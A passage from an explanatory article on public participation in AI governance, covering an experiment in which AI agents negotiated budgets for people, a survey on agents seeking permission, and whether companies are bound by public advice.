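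In early trials with simulated people, the agents agreed on general statements almost at once. The researchers therefore had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data, so that more money for one meant less for another. They scored each result by how closely it matched what a person wanted. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences add up to 40. The score is 100 minus half of that, or 80.

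Across 5,947 discussions, the simulated people got budgets closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Having their agents speak later also helped. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on the other four models tested, and agents built on Mistral Large had less. Because the researchers assigned these features at random, the results are good evidence that an agent's influence depends on more than its user's wishes. A public process that let people choose their own models could therefore give some of them more say than others.

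The researchers then recruited 746 people in the United States. Each person tried three procedures, in random order: joining the agents' discussion directly, being represented by an agent, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single system. On this scale, representation by an agent closed only about half of the gap between the single system and direct discussion, but it closed 68% on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a measure of fairness.

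People can be satisfied with a procedure that ignores them, so these ratings are weak evidence of responsiveness. The "direct" discussion also included only one human, alongside four agents with invented views. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. People may miss a chance to rethink their views when an agent argues for them. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation without replacing it.

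### Who has to follow the result

The Collective Intelligence Project has continued to consult people about AI. In its survey of more than 1,000 people in several regions, *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten preferred AI agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations. The findings went to a forum on AI agents that includes Meta and PayPal, but the project says only that they are "informing" it.

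| Exercise | What people decided or advised on | Who had to follow the result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles for an experimental model | Nobody |
| Collective Intelligence Project's survey | How AI agents should behave | Nobody |
| Anthis and colleagues' experiment | Budgets in a research exercise | Nobody |
| Local ballot measures | Limits on data centres | Local authorities, where the measure was binding |

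Advice can still have an effect, since a company that ignores it may face criticism. But the company can follow only the advice it likes, and then opinion and policy will agree without the public having much influence. In the same survey, 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. If people acted on that view, they could give up their power to bind anyone.

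A company could instead bind itself, for example with a charter that requires a citizens' assembly to approve any model more capable than the last. Every decisive coalition for training such a model would then have to include enough assembly members to approve it. But whoever could amend the charter could remove the requirement, so it would be more secure in a law that the company could not change.
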